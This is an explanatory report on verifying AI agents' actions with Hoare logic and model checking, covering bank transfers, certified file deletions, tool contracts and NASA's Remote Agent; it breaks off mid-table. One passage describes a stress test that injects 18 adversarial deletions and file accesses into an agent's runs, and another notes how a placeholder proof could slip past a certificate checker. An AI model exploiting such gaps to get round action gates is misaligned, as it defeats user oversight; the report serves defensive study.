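# Checking AI action specifications with Hoare logic and model checking

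## Action specifications and the two ways of checking them

An AI agent is a program in which a model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions such as moving money, deleting a file or changing a booking, and other software carries them out. An action specification is a precise statement of when the agent may take an action and what that action must and must not change. Computer scientists have worked on proving such statements about ordinary programs since the 1960s, and two of their methods apply here. Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving, command by command, that code starting in one kind of state ends in another. Model checking is an automatic search through every state that a model of a system can reach. Both methods check the action and its effects, and neither depends on how the agent chose the action.

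### What a specification contains

An action that transfers money between two bank accounts has three parameters: the paying account, the receiving account and the amount, a. The paying account has balance b and the receiving account has balance c. The precondition is what must be true before the agent acts: a is more than 0, the two accounts are different, and b is at least a. The postcondition is what must be true after the action finishes: b has fallen by a, and c has risen by a. A frame condition specifies what an action leaves unchanged, which here is every other account and every other record. Without it, code that made the transfer correctly but also emptied a third account would meet the specification.

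Even the small clauses of the precondition matter. If the bank drops the requirement that a be more than 0, a transfer of −50 passes the test b ≥ a for any account in credit, and it moves 50 from the recipient to the sender without checking the recipient's balance. If the bank drops the requirement that the accounts differ, a transfer from an account to itself cannot meet the postcondition, because one balance cannot be both lower and higher by a.

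An action class consists of all the calls that fall under one action specification. For the transfer, the class contains every amount, between every pair of accounts, at every balance. A tester can try only some of these calls. Suppose a programmer writes the check as b + 1 ≥ a instead of b ≥ a, with money counted in whole cents. The code then goes wrong only when the amount exceeds the balance by exactly one cent. If amounts and balances each run up to a million euros, there are about 10¹⁶ pairs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take some three hundred years. A good tester would try the boundary first, but has to think of it. *Hoare Logic and Model Checking* (Alan Mycroft, 2016) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. A proof treats a and b as variables, so it holds for the whole class at once. With the faulty check,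 the proof fails at the step where b + 1 ≥ a would have to imply b − a ≥ 0.

### Proof by deduction

Hoare logic is based on an idea from Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Floyd attached a proposition to every connection in a flowchart. For each command, he required a proof that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is also true. If all those proofs succeed and the program starts with a true proposition, then by induction on the number of commands, the final proposition will be true if the program finishes. Floyd called the formula to be proved at each command the verification condition, a term still in use.

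Two years later Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over from flowcharts to program text, and acknowledged the debt. His notation, now known as the Hoare triple, is {P} C {Q}. It is the claim that if the precondition P holds and the code C runs to its end, the postcondition Q holds then. (Hoare put the braces round the code; later authors moved them.) One triple about the transfer is

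{b ≥ a} b := b − a {b ≥ 0}

where the sign := stands for assignment: the computer works out the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left.

To prove this, one needs a rule for assignment and a rule for adjusting conditions. The assignment axiom is

{Q[E/x]} x := E {Q}

where Q[E/x] is the condition Q with the expression E written in place of every x. The axiom works from the end backwards, which many people find odd at first. The reason is that x is about to receive the value of E, so whatever has to be true of x afterwards must already be true of E beforehand. A version that works forwards, making the substitution in the postcondition, looks more natural and is wrong. As Mycroft shows, it would let one prove that if x is 0 and the program sets x to 1, then 1 equals 0. The rule of consequence lets one replace a precondition with any condition that implies it, and a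 postcondition with any condition that it implies.

With b ≥ 0 for Q and b − a for E, the assignment axiom gives {b − a ≥ 0} b := b − a {b ≥ 0}. By arithmetic, b ≥ a implies b − a ≥ 0, so the rule of consequence gives {b ≥ a} b := b − a {b ≥ 0}. This proves that, for every a and b, transferring an amount a from a balance b leaves the balance at or above 0 if b was at least a beforehand.

The transfer has two commands, b := b − a and then c := c + a. The sequence rule lets us conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}. To compare the final balances with the starting ones, the proof needs names for the starting values, b₀ and c₀, which must not appear in the code. The postcondition is then b = b₀ − a and c = c₀ + a. Working back through the second command turns the condition on c into c + a = c₀ + a, which simplifies to c = c₀. Working back through the first turns the condition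 on b into b − a = b₀ − a, which simplifies to b = b₀. These two conditions are the definitions of b₀ and c₀, so the triple holds. The frame condition can be expressed in the same way. For any other account with balance d, we add d = d₀ to both the precondition and the postcondition. Neither command assigns to d, so the substitutions leave that clause unchanged. Pulte's *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, a later version of the same Cambridge course, uses such names to specify that a program must not alter its inputs.

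Loops are harder. The loop rule is: if {P and B} C {P}, then {P} while B do C {P and not B}. A condition P of this kind is an invariant: it is true at the start and stays true after every round. Hoare illustrated the rule with division by repeated subtraction, and his program reads equally well as a standing order that pays instalments of a for as long as the balance covers another one:

n := 0; while a ≤ b do (b := b − a; n := n + 1)

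Here n counts the payments. The invariant is b₀ = b + a × n, which means that the money still in the account plus the money already paid equals the money there at the start. It holds before the loop, when n is 0. Each round subtracts a from b and adds a to a × n, so the sum stays the same. The invariant therefore still holds when the loop stops, so no money has gone missing. The loop stops only when its test fails, so b is less than a and the account holds too little for another instalment. Hoare's formal proof of the division program runs to twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

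If a is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because a Hoare triple covers only runs that end. This is called partial correctness. Total correctness adds that the program always ends. Hoare conceded that his rules gave no basis for proving this, but Floyd already had a method, which is to find a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. In the standing order, that quantity is the balance, a whole number of cents that falls by a in each round and never drops below 0 inside the loop. The balance falls only if a is more than 0, so the precondition must include this condition for total correctness, though not for partial correctness.

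One can also run the reasoning the other way and ask what precondition a given postcondition calls for. This is the weakest precondition, which goes back to Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. The weakest precondition of code C for a goal Q, written wp(C, Q), is the condition that is true of exactly those starting states from which C is certain to end with Q true. (A "liberal" variant, wlp, drops the demand that C end, and {P} C {Q} holds exactly when P implies wlp(C, Q).) The rules for computing it are short:

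- for an assignment, wp(x := E, Q) is Q[E/x];
- for a sequence, wp(C₁; C₂, Q) is wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q));
- for a choice, wp(if S then C₁ else C₂, Q) is the pair of claims "S implies wp(C₁, Q)" and "not S implies wp(C₂, Q)".

For the bare subtraction b := b − a, we can calculate from the postcondition b ≥ 0 that the weakest precondition is b ≥ a. A stricter condition would block harmless transfers, and a weaker one would allow overdrafts. If the code checks the balance itself, subtracting when b ≥ a and otherwise doing nothing, the calculation gives one claim for each branch. The first, that b ≥ a implies b − a ≥ 0, is always true. The second is that b < a implies b ≥ 0. For a positive a, the two together are equivalent to b ≥ 0, so the caller only needs to ensure that the account is not already overdrawn.

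For code without loops, a program can do all of this mechanically and pass the verification conditions to an automatic theorem prover. A loop in general has no finite formula to compute, so somebody has to write down the invariant. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre encoded Floyd's program for adding up n numbers in the verification tool Why3. Besides the precondition and the postcondition, he had to supply the loop invariant, which states that the running total equals the sum of the elements so far, and a quantity that decreases in each iteration.

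These proofs assume ordinary whole-number arithmetic, which no computer can implement in full. Hoare listed three things that may happen when a sum grows too large for the machine: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the largest number available, or the count starts again from 0. In the last case, c := c + a could reduce a recipient's very large balance to almost nothing, even though the proof is correct. Hoare proposed stating the choice of arithmetic in the preconditions, where a reader can see it. A trusted assumption is a statement that a proof relies on but does not establish, and every proof about an agent's actions has some.

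### Search through every state

A Hoare triple relates the state before a piece of code runs to the state after it finishes. Many requirements for an agent concern what happens in between, or how several actions interact. Model checking starts from a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and the steps that lead from one state to another. A run is a path through these steps. Almost any process that happens in steps can be described this way. Mycroft turns Hoare's division program into a transition system in which each state consists of the number of the next line and the values of the four variables.

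People divide claims about runs into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as a balance below 0. A liveness property is a claim that something required eventually happens, such as the payment or refusal of every transfer a customer orders. An agent that does nothing keeps every balance at or above 0, so a useless agent may satisfy a specification that has only safety properties. The division also applies to the two sorts of correctness above. The claim that a program never ends with a wrong result is a safety property, and the claim that it ends is a liveness property.

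Temporal logic is a formal language for claims about order and time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if every run from the starting state does. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G(b ≥ 0) means that the balance never drops below 0, and G(ordered ⇒ F settled) means that every order is settled, either immediately or later. The operators X and U mean "in the next state" and "until".

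Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching logic. Its formulas describe a state and all its possible futures, and each operator has a prefix: A for "on every path" or E for "on some path". AG(b ≥ 0) is equivalent to the LTL formula G(b ≥ 0). But AG(EF cancelled), the claim that from every reachable state some path leads to cancellation, has no LTL equivalent. Mycroft argues this by comparing a system that can either keep waiting or cancel with one that can only wait. Every run of the second is also a run of the first, so any LTL formula true of all runs of the first is also true of the second. But cancellation is always possible in the first and never in the second, so no LTL formula can express that possibility. If a person should be able to stop an agent at any moment, one would want to check that cancellation is always possible, because the person need not actually stop it.

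To check a claim of the form AG p, a model checker collects states in rounds. It begins with the starting state, adds every state one step away, then every state one step from those, until a round adds nothing new. Then it tests p in each collected state. The procedure always ends if the number of states is finite, although that number can grow explosively with the size of the system. If p fails somewhere, the checker takes a failing state from the earliest round that contains one, finds a state in the previous round that leads to it in one step, and repeats this back to the starting state. The resulting path is a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. For a liveness property, a counterexample is a run on which the required event never happens, which in a finite model can take the form of a path into a cycle. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received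 the Turing Award for model checking, and industry adopted it for hardware before software.

### Two transfers at once

An account holds 100. Two transfers of 70 each, A and B, start at the same time. Each checks whether the balance is at least 70, subtracts 70 if it is, and otherwise leaves the balance unchanged.

Each transfer is correct on its own. The calculation above shows that if the balance is at least 0 before a self-checking transfer, it is at least 0 afterwards. The transfers are also correct when run one after the other, by the sequence rule with b ≥ 0 as the intermediate condition. In either order, the second transfer does not go through because only 30 is left in the account.

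In the model given to the model checker, the check and the subtraction are separate steps, and the steps of A and B can come in any order. Each transfer is in one of four positions: it has not started, it has passed the check for enough money, it has been paid, or it has been refused. A state consists of the positions of both transfers and the balance, and eleven states are reachable.

| State | Transfer A | Transfer B | Balance | Next states |
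|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not started | not started | 100 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | checked | not started | 100 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | not started | checked | 100 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | paid | not started | 30 | 7 |
| 5 | checked | checked | 100 | 8, 9 |
| 6 | not started | paid | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | paid | refused | 30 | none |
| 8 | paid | checked | 30 | 11 |
| 9 | checked | paid | 30 | 11 |
| 10 | refused | paid | 30 | none |
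| 11 | paid | paid | −40 | none |

The search starts with 1 state, grows to 3, 6, 10 and then 11, and finds no new states in the next round. The property G(b ≥ 0) fails only in state 11. One counterexample is the path 1, 2, 5, 8, 11. A checks the balance and finds 100, then B does the same. A subtracts, leaving 30, and then B subtracts, leaving −40. B's check was correct when B made it, but the balance had changed by the time B subtracted. The liveness property still holds in this faulty system, because each transfer is either paid or refused within four steps.

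Four of the six complete runs through the table end at −40, but the fault can still be hard to find by testing. On a real machine, the gap between the check and the subtraction may last microseconds, so a tester could run the pair thousands of times without triggering the fault. The gap is longer for an agent that reads a balance with one tool call, deliberates, and pays with another.

Each transfer has a valid triple, but the proof goes wrong when it combines them. It assumes that if {P} C {Q} and {P′} C′ {Q′} hold, then running C and C′ side by side from "P and P′" leads to "Q and Q′". That rule would prove that state 11 cannot occur. Mycroft points out that the rule is unsound, and Hoare expressly left parallel execution out of his 1969 rules. Separation logic, a later extension of Hoare logic for reasoning about memory, has a sound rule of the same shape, which applies only when the two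 pieces of code use separate parts of memory and separate variables. Two transfers among four different accounts could meet that condition, but two transfers from the same account cannot.

Susan Owicki, in her 1975 thesis at Cornell under David Gries, found a test for code that shares variables. One writes out the proof of each piece with all its intermediate conditions, then shows that no step of the other piece can make any of those conditions false. Proofs that pass are free of interference and may be joined. In the proof for A, the condition between check and subtraction is b ≥ 70. B's subtraction also starts from b ≥ 70, so the test requires {b ≥ 70} b := b − 70 {b ≥ 70}. By the assignment axiom, that postcondition needs b ≥ 140 beforehand, but the account holds 100. The proof therefore fails at the same place as the counterexample, between A's check and its subtraction. The proof also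 shows, as a single run cannot, that these two transfers could overlap without harm if the account held 140 or more.

The solution is to make the check and the subtraction a single indivisible step, so that nothing can happen between them. This removes states 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 11, which all contain a transfer that has checked but not yet paid, or can only be reached through such a state. States 1, 4, 6, 7 and 10 remain, and the balance is never below 30 in any of them. In the proof, B can no longer act at a point where b ≥ 70 must hold, a condition which B could make false. The only condition B could still affect is b ≥ 0, and B's own triple shows that B preserves it. The search covers only two transfers of 70 from a balance of 100. The proof, with letters in place of the numbers, covers every positive amount and every non-negative starting balance, and it extends to any number of transfers.

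Programmers usually make a step indivisible with a lock, a variable that a process sets before it touches shared data and clears afterwards. Mycroft models two threads that do this and shows that they can never both be in the protected part at once. But his model treats testing and setting the lock as one step, and he remarks that it is not so obvious that the model is correct. If a machine tested and set the lock in two steps, A and B would race for the lock, since both could find it clear before either set it. His result therefore assumes that this step is indivisible, and someone has to check that assumption against the actual hardware or database.

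### What each method needs from people

Deduction requires loop invariants and, in longer programs, other intermediate conditions. In 2016, Mycroft called automating this work "an artificial intelligence problem", because whoever writes the conditions has to understand why the program works. The theorem prover may still fail to prove a true formula, since no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, and a person then has to help it.

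Model checking needs no invariants, but the simple search described above needs a finite model, and people usually have to decide what goes into it. The eleven-state table leaves out the recipients, the bank's fees and any deposit that might arrive halfway through. A model that leaves out detail so that it can be checked is called an abstraction, and its results apply to the real system only as far as the missing detail makes no difference. If an engineer models the check and the subtraction as one step when the bank's software performs them as two, the model will have five states and the search will find no errors, but that result won't apply to the bank's software.

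Neither invariants nor models help if the specification itself is wrong. Pulte distinguishes verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the expectations behind it. Suppose a bank specified the transfer only by the postcondition b ≥ 0. The command b := 0, which wipes out the customer's balance, satisfies that, and Hoare's rules prove it. Mycroft gives the example of an instruction to set Y to the maximum of X and Y. A natural postcondition is Y = max(X, Y), but the program Y := X meets it whatever Y was before, because afterwards the two are equal. The fix is to refer to the starting values, as b₀ and c₀ do above. A proof would not have revealed the mistake, because the wrong program provably meets the specification. A single test with X = 1 and Y = 5 would have exposed it, which is one reason Pulte advises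 using the heavier methods alongside testing rather than instead of it.

Hoare claimed that his method can prove a program correct, provided that the user's intentions can be described rigorously by assertions about the values of variables. This is easy enough for the sums in a transfer, but it is much less clear how to express as a condition on variables that the customer really asked for this payment to this person.

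## Proving that a file deletion is permitted

A bank can usually reverse a mistaken transfer, but nobody can restore a deleted file that has no backup. File deletion is one of the worked examples that Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses to apply Hoare logic to agents. A user tells an agent to tidy a folder of project notes by deleting drafts older than 30 days and merging the remaining notes into one document. The language model only proposes each deletion. A small separate program compares the proposal with a written rule, carries it out if the rule allows, and issues a certificate, which is a record containing proofs that a machine can check. The agent may delete the file at path p only if four clauses are true:

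- there is a file at p;
- the user owns it;
- p lies in a folder that the user has opened to the agent;
- the file is more than 30 days old.

Perm(p) will stand for all four together.

### The rule as a triple

The state σ is a table that gives the owner, timestamp and content of the file at each path. Let σ − p be the same table without the row for p. A deletion is then an assignment, and with σ₀ as the name of the starting table the triple is

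{Perm(p) and σ = σ₀} σ := σ − p {σ = σ₀ − p}

By the assignment axiom, the postcondition holds after the deletion if σ − p = σ₀ − p holds before it. This follows from σ = σ₀, which completes the proof without using Perm(p). The deletion removes a row from a table in the same way whoever owns the file, so the triple would still be true if the precondition omitted permission. A triple does not cover runs that start where its precondition is false, so this one does not by itself stop an agent from deleting a colleague's file.

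There are two ways to give the permission clauses force. Koomullil requires a proof of Perm(p) at every call, for the actual file and the recorded state. Alternatively, an engineer can put the test into the code,

if Perm(p) then σ := σ − p else do nothing

and prove a different postcondition: every row is the same at the end as at the start, except that the row for p may be missing if Perm(p) was true at the start. If Perm(p) is true, only that row disappears, which the exception covers. If Perm(p) is false, nothing changes. The only precondition is σ = σ₀, which just names the starting table, so the proof covers every path the agent could propose, including paths that don't exist. The engineer can finish it before anyone switches the agent on. The only thing left for the moment of the call is to compute whether Perm(p) is true.

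In Koomullil's example, the agent first proposes deleting notes/old_meeting.md. The file exists, the user owns it, it is in the permitted folder, and it is 52 days old, so all four comparisons are true. Later the agent proposes deleting notes/shared/team_design.md, whose owner is "team", so the ownership comparison is false and the program blocks the deletion.

### Several deletions in a row

To chain the deletion of p₁ with that of p₂, the sequence rule needs an intermediate condition that implies Perm(p₂). After the first deletion, the table is σ₀ − p₁. If the two paths differ, the row for p₂ is unchanged, so Perm(p₂) still holds if it held at the start. If the paths are the same, the second deletion fails the first clause of Perm, because the file no longer exists. The argument extends to any number of different files that all satisfy Perm at the start. After k deletions, the table lacks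 the rows for the first k files, and Perm still holds for every file left on the list. The age clause stays true as time passes during the run, because files only get older unless somebody edits them.

Koomullil calls the chain a trajectory certificate. It is a list of single-action certificates with a proof that each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. In the example, for which Koomullil invented the numbers, the program carries out seven of nine proposed deletions and blocks two because the user doesn't own those files. The merging step can then go ahead because its precondition is that every surviving note exists. The program checks each step as the agent proposes it, whereas the airline agent discussed later needs a proof of its whole plan before the first action.

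### Protecting the other files

If the postcondition were only "there is no file at p", a program that empties the entire folder would satisfy it. Hoare's rules would prove this, because substituting an empty table for σ turns the postcondition into "an empty table has no row for p", which is always true. Perm(p₂) also could not be derived for the next deletion in a chain, because "p₁ is gone" implies nothing about p₂.

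The missing part is the frame condition that no other file changes, meaning that for every path q other than p, the row for q is the same before and after. Koomullil's postcondition includes this, because the equation σ′ = σ − p, where σ′ is the new table, determines every row. But the postcondition constrains only what is in the table, which has no column for access rights, so a program that deleted the right file and made all the others readable to strangers would still meet the specification.

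An equation for the whole state is also awkward when the state is large or when several teams maintain different parts of it. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, lets a specification mention only the part that an action touches. The formula p ↦ f describes a state that consists of exactly one file, f, at path p, and emp describes the empty state. The formula A ∗ B means that the state splits into two parts with no overlap, one satisfying A and the other B. The specification of a deletion is then very short:

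{p ↦ f} delete p {emp}

The frame rule extends it to larger states. From {A} C {B} one may conclude {A ∗ R} C {B ∗ R}, for any R that mentions no variable that C assigns to. With another file as R, this gives

{p ↦ f ∗ q ↦ g} delete p {q ↦ g}

and R could just as well describe a million files.

The frame rule is sound because triples in this logic also require that code starting in a state that satisfies the precondition touch nothing outside that state, except what it creates. A program that deletes both p and q fails the short specification because the precondition covers only p, so trying to delete q is an error. A single command meaning "delete whatever exists" would break the frame rule, because its effect depends on how much exists, so the logic cannot have it as a basic command. The precondition of a wildcard deletion has to include the folder's list of files.

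Researchers have used separation logic to prove that a complete file system, FSCQ, works correctly even when the machine crashes halfway through an operation. Koomullil only sketches how separation logic would work for agents' actions.

### What the proof checker verifies

The certificates are written for Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object really has the type claimed for it. An action certificate contains the action, its arguments, the states before and after, and the two conditions. It must also contain three proofs:

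- the precondition is true of the state before;
- the postcondition is true of the two states;
- executing the action on the first state gives the second.

The kernel can compute each condition, so the proof that 52 is more than 30 is a calculation. For the team's file, "owner = user" evaluates to false, so no proof of it exists and nobody can complete the certificate.

Koomullil also proved in advance that every step in any trajectory certificate satisfies its conditions. This follows almost directly from the definition, because building a trajectory certificate requires proving that each step does so. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the calculation at each call.

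"Executing" here means applying a function to the table. The kernel never reads the disk, so the proof assumes that the table matches the disk and that the operating system's deletion does to the disk what the function does to the table. A certificate contains the resulting state, so it is complete only after the action. If the postcondition is false after a real deletion, the check reports the damage too late to prevent it. The compiled example in Koomullil's Lean code is a counter with three steps of whole-number arithmetic, so the file example is still only a design.

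Lean lets users declare a statement true without proof, as an axiom. It also has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", and a certificate that used it throughout would pass the kernel's type check. Koomullil therefore adds a second check, in which Lean lists every axiom a proof relies on. The auditor rejects the certificate if the list contains anything except Lean's three standard axioms and those the certificate declares. For the action certificates, the list is empty. Koomullil calls their proofs axiom-free, meaning that every step is a calculation from the definitions. But his certificates for checking answers against documents declare as an axiom that a language model has correctly judged whether a passage supports a claim.

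An empty list of axioms rules out hidden mathematical assumptions, but not mistakes in the rule. Koomullil explains that it shows the kernel computed the property correctly, but does not show that "the property is the right one". In his example, the user asked the agent to delete drafts, but none of the four clauses tests whether a file is a draft. A signed contract that has been in the notes folder for 52 days satisfies all of them. In his published sketch, the precondition is also a field of the certificate. A certificate whose precondition was "true" would pass the kernel for any file, so an auditor has to compare that field with the rule the user set.

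Koomullil also tested a gate that checks preconditions in a small file system with nine tools and five tasks. He had planned to put malicious instructions in the text the agent read, but GPT-5, the model behind the agent, refused more than 95% of them. He therefore inserted 18 adversarial actions directly into the agent's runs. These included access to files outside the permitted folder, deletions of recent files or other people's files, and six deletions in a row when the limit was five. The gate blocked 12 of the 18, while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions.

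The 67% result fell well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. All six actions that got through satisfied the rules as he had written them, so every failure he found was in the rules rather than the checking. Five were deletions within the limit of five, and the sixth moved a recent file, which was permitted because the rule for moving files had no age clause. He chose the 18 actions by hand, so the percentage is a poor guide to other settings.

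### A change between the check and the deletion

Suppose the program reads the table at 10:00:00 and finds that old_meeting.md is 52 days old. One second later, the user saves a page of new text in it. At 10:00:02, the program deletes the file. Perm(p) was true at the check but false at the deletion, because the file was then one second old.

Checking the postcondition afterwards does not reveal that the user has lost a page of work. The final table is σ₀ − p, as the postcondition requires, because the deletion removed the only row that the user had changed. All three proofs in the certificate also succeed.

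As with the two overlapping transfers, another program's step, here saving the file, makes the checked condition false before the action. Another program could also replace a folder in the path with a link to a different folder, and the deletion would then remove a file that nobody had checked.

A lock on the file prevents changes between the check and the deletion if every program that writes to the file respects the lock. Another solution is conditional deletion. The storage system gives each file a version number that increases with every change, and deletes the file only if the number still matches the one the program read during its check. The comparison and the deletion must be one indivisible step. If the numbers match, nobody has changed the file's owner or content since the check, and the file can only have got older, so Perm(p) is still true when the file is deleted. The proof relies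 on the trusted assumption that every relevant change, including a change of owner, increases the version number.

### Contracts checked against a record

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a Hoare-style contract to each tool that a language model can call. The system keeps a trusted record of named, typed values. A tool's precondition is a test on this record, and its postcondition is a test on the record and the tool's output. When the model requests a tool, the system finds up to ten candidates, drops those whose preconditions are false, and runs one of the rest. It adds the output to the record if the postcondition holds, and otherwise discards the output and tries another tool. In one example, a weather service returns the temperature but not the humidity that the postcondition requires, so the system tries a second service.

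Liu and colleagues argue from these rules, before any call runs, that only outputs that have passed their tests can enter the record. The system checks at run time whether a particular call passes. Their guarantee covers the record but not the outside world. Discarding a bad weather report is harmless, but discarding the output of a tool that has deleted a file doesn't bring the file back. The published algorithm also tests the precondition before the model fills in the tool's arguments, so a rule about the owner of the file named in the call would work only if that file were already in the record. Because the record is a copy, it can also go out of date, and the two-second gap in the deletion example could grow to the length of the agent's whole session.

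Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four language models on two benchmarks. ToolBench has more than 16,000 web services, and MCP-Universe has tasks on live servers, of which they used those on navigation, code repositories and finance. They compared it with five other methods of planning tool calls, and ToolChain* was usually the strongest of these. They also switched off parts of the contracts to see what each contributed. The average success rates on MCP-Universe, in percent, were:

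| Method | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate, full contracts | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| ToolChain* | 51.5 | 34.2 |

The lead over ToolChain* is based on few tasks. With GPT-5.2, the two methods solved 45.5% and 39.4% of the 33 repository tasks in MCP-Universe, a difference of two tasks. Removing the contracts had a much larger effect with both models. Across MCP-Universe, the contracts rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, 17.6% on preconditions and 11.8% on postconditions. The most common postcondition failure was an empty result that the service had reported as a success. Liu and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents completed, but not how many harmful actions the contracts prevented.

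### How often preconditions are false

Coding agents regularly propose calls that cannot work. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as hallucinated if at least one of its assumed conditions is false in the workspace just before it runs. For example, an agent might try to run a script that doesn't exist or import a function that a package doesn't contain. In this report's terms, such calls have false preconditions.

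The researchers started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in code repositories, and kept one run for each combination of bug and outcome. This left 3,560 failed and 838 successful runs, with 120,801 calls in all. They used error messages to find calls that might have false preconditions. Two of them independently judged each candidate against the state of the workspace, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 calls with false preconditions, about 8% of the total. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Wrong assumptions about files and folders accounted for 43% of these calls, and wrong assumptions about Python packages and names for 42%. When an agent recovered from such a call that had failed on execution, it typically needed three more steps and about 22,400 tokens.

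Because the search began with error messages, the sample leaves out calls that ran without error but should not have run. Shan and colleagues studied the conditions a call needs in order to work, and deleting a colleague's file meets them all if the file exists and the operating system allows the deletion. Their 8% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents break rules like Perm(p). It does show that agents are often wrong about their own workspace, so a gate should look up a file's owner and age itself instead of taking them from the agent.

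The StateMirror detector extracts conditions from each proposed call, such as "this file exists", and tests them against the live workspace without changing anything. It does not prove anything in advance. On 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs of four coding agents, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the calls with false preconditions. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the best of three language models given the same job typically took about 18 seconds and was less accurate. In a live trial on 79 tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8%, and the agents solved as many tasks as before. Reading the workspace a millisecond or two before the call leaves very little time for it to change in between, but only combining the check and the action into one indivisible step removes that gap.

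If StateMirror cannot determine whether a condition is true, it lets the call go ahead. That is reasonable when the worst result is an error message and a few wasted steps. For a deletion, the gate should refuse the call if a condition is undetermined, as Koomullil's design does, because there is no certificate without a proof of the precondition.

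## NASA's Remote Agent and the error that testing missed

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI program called the Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched seven months earlier to test new technology. Less than a day later, the program stopped carrying out its plan because of a gap between a check and the action that depended on it. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used model checking to find an error of the same form in another part of the program. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both episodes.

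Operators on Earth sent the Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it generated the commands itself. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, and an executive carried out the tasks by sending commands to the spacecraft. A third program, Livingstone, used the commands and sensor readings to infer which devices were working. None of these programs contained a language model. The 1997 study concerned the executive.

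### The executive and its lock table

The executive runs many tasks at once, and their needs can conflict. A task that takes pictures for navigation needs the camera on, while another task may need it off. So before a task brings about a condition such as "the camera is on", it must lock that condition in a shared table, which stops other tasks from bringing about the opposite. Each entry in the table has a flag that shows whether the task has achieved the condition yet. A separate database records which conditions currently hold on board.

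A condition is broken if a task has locked and achieved it but the database shows that it no longer holds. The flag that marks a condition as achieved is needed because a task may lock "the camera is on" before it switches the camera on. When a condition breaks, the executive must interrupt every task that depends on it. A daemon, or background program, sleeps until the lock table or the database changes, then compares the two and starts a recovery if they don't match.

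Havelund and colleagues checked two requirements:

- Release: a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- Abort: if a condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

The release requirement is a postcondition for every task. The researchers wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task's code, a condition that must be true whenever a run reaches that point. The abort requirement is a liveness property, written in temporal logic as G(broken ⇒ F informed), where "informed" means that all the dependent tasks have ended. It sets no deadline, so an abort after three hours would satisfy it. Pecheur notes in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* that classic model checking has no clocks, and that the tools that add them are less mature.

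### From Lisp to a model

The researchers used SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann designed at Bell Labs for systems in which several processes run side by side. By the time of the study, people had used it to find design errors in software as detailed as the code that controls telephone exchanges, according to *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997). The model is a program in PROMELA, a language with variables, loops, choices and messages between processes. PROMELA leaves open which process takes the next step, and SPIN searches through the possible orders. SPIN saves time by not trying every order of steps that cannot affect each other.

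To check a formula in linear temporal logic, SPIN negates it and builds an automaton, a small transition system that accepts exactly the runs on which the original formula is false. It then steps the automaton and the model forward together. Any run that both allow is a counterexample, and if there is none, the formula holds in the model.

The part of the executive under study had about 3,000 lines of Lisp code, and the PROMELA model had 500. The model kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. It also included only a few tasks and conditions, because the number of states grows very quickly with the number of processes. Together, K processes with N states each can have up to N^K states, so six processes with ten states each can have up to a million.

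The researchers translated the daemon almost line by line. It repeats two steps forever:

1. Compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch.
2. If no event has occurred since the last look, sleep until the next one.

An event here is a change to the lock table or the database. Each event sends a signal, but a signal wakes only a process that is already asleep, so the daemon could miss a change that occurred during step 1. To prevent this, the programmers made every event also add 1 to a counter. The daemon stores the total from its last check, and if the total has changed, it repeats the loop instead of sleeping.

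Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks in April and May 1997. The checking took about one week. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, which took between half a second and 20 seconds. Almost all the effort was therefore human work on the model, which Pecheur calls "the tough job".

### What SPIN found

The search revealed five errors. One violated the release requirement and three violated the abort requirement. The fifth was a harmless inefficiency, a piece of code that ran twice instead of once. The four serious errors all arose because steps of different processes could interleave in an order the programmers had not expected.

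The release error was in the code meant to ensure that a task released its locks before it ended, even if the daemon interrupted it. This protection covered all of the task's code except the release itself. If a condition broke just as a task was about to release its lock, the daemon could interrupt the release, and the task would end with the lock still in the table.

One of the abort errors was a lost signal in the daemon. The table shows it step by step, using the camera as an example and made-up counts.

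| Step | What happens | Event count | Count the daemon remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no mismatch. | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The daemon compares the two counts and finds them equal. | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | The camera fails. The database changes and sends a signal, but the daemon is not asleep yet, so the signal has no effect. | 8 | 7 |
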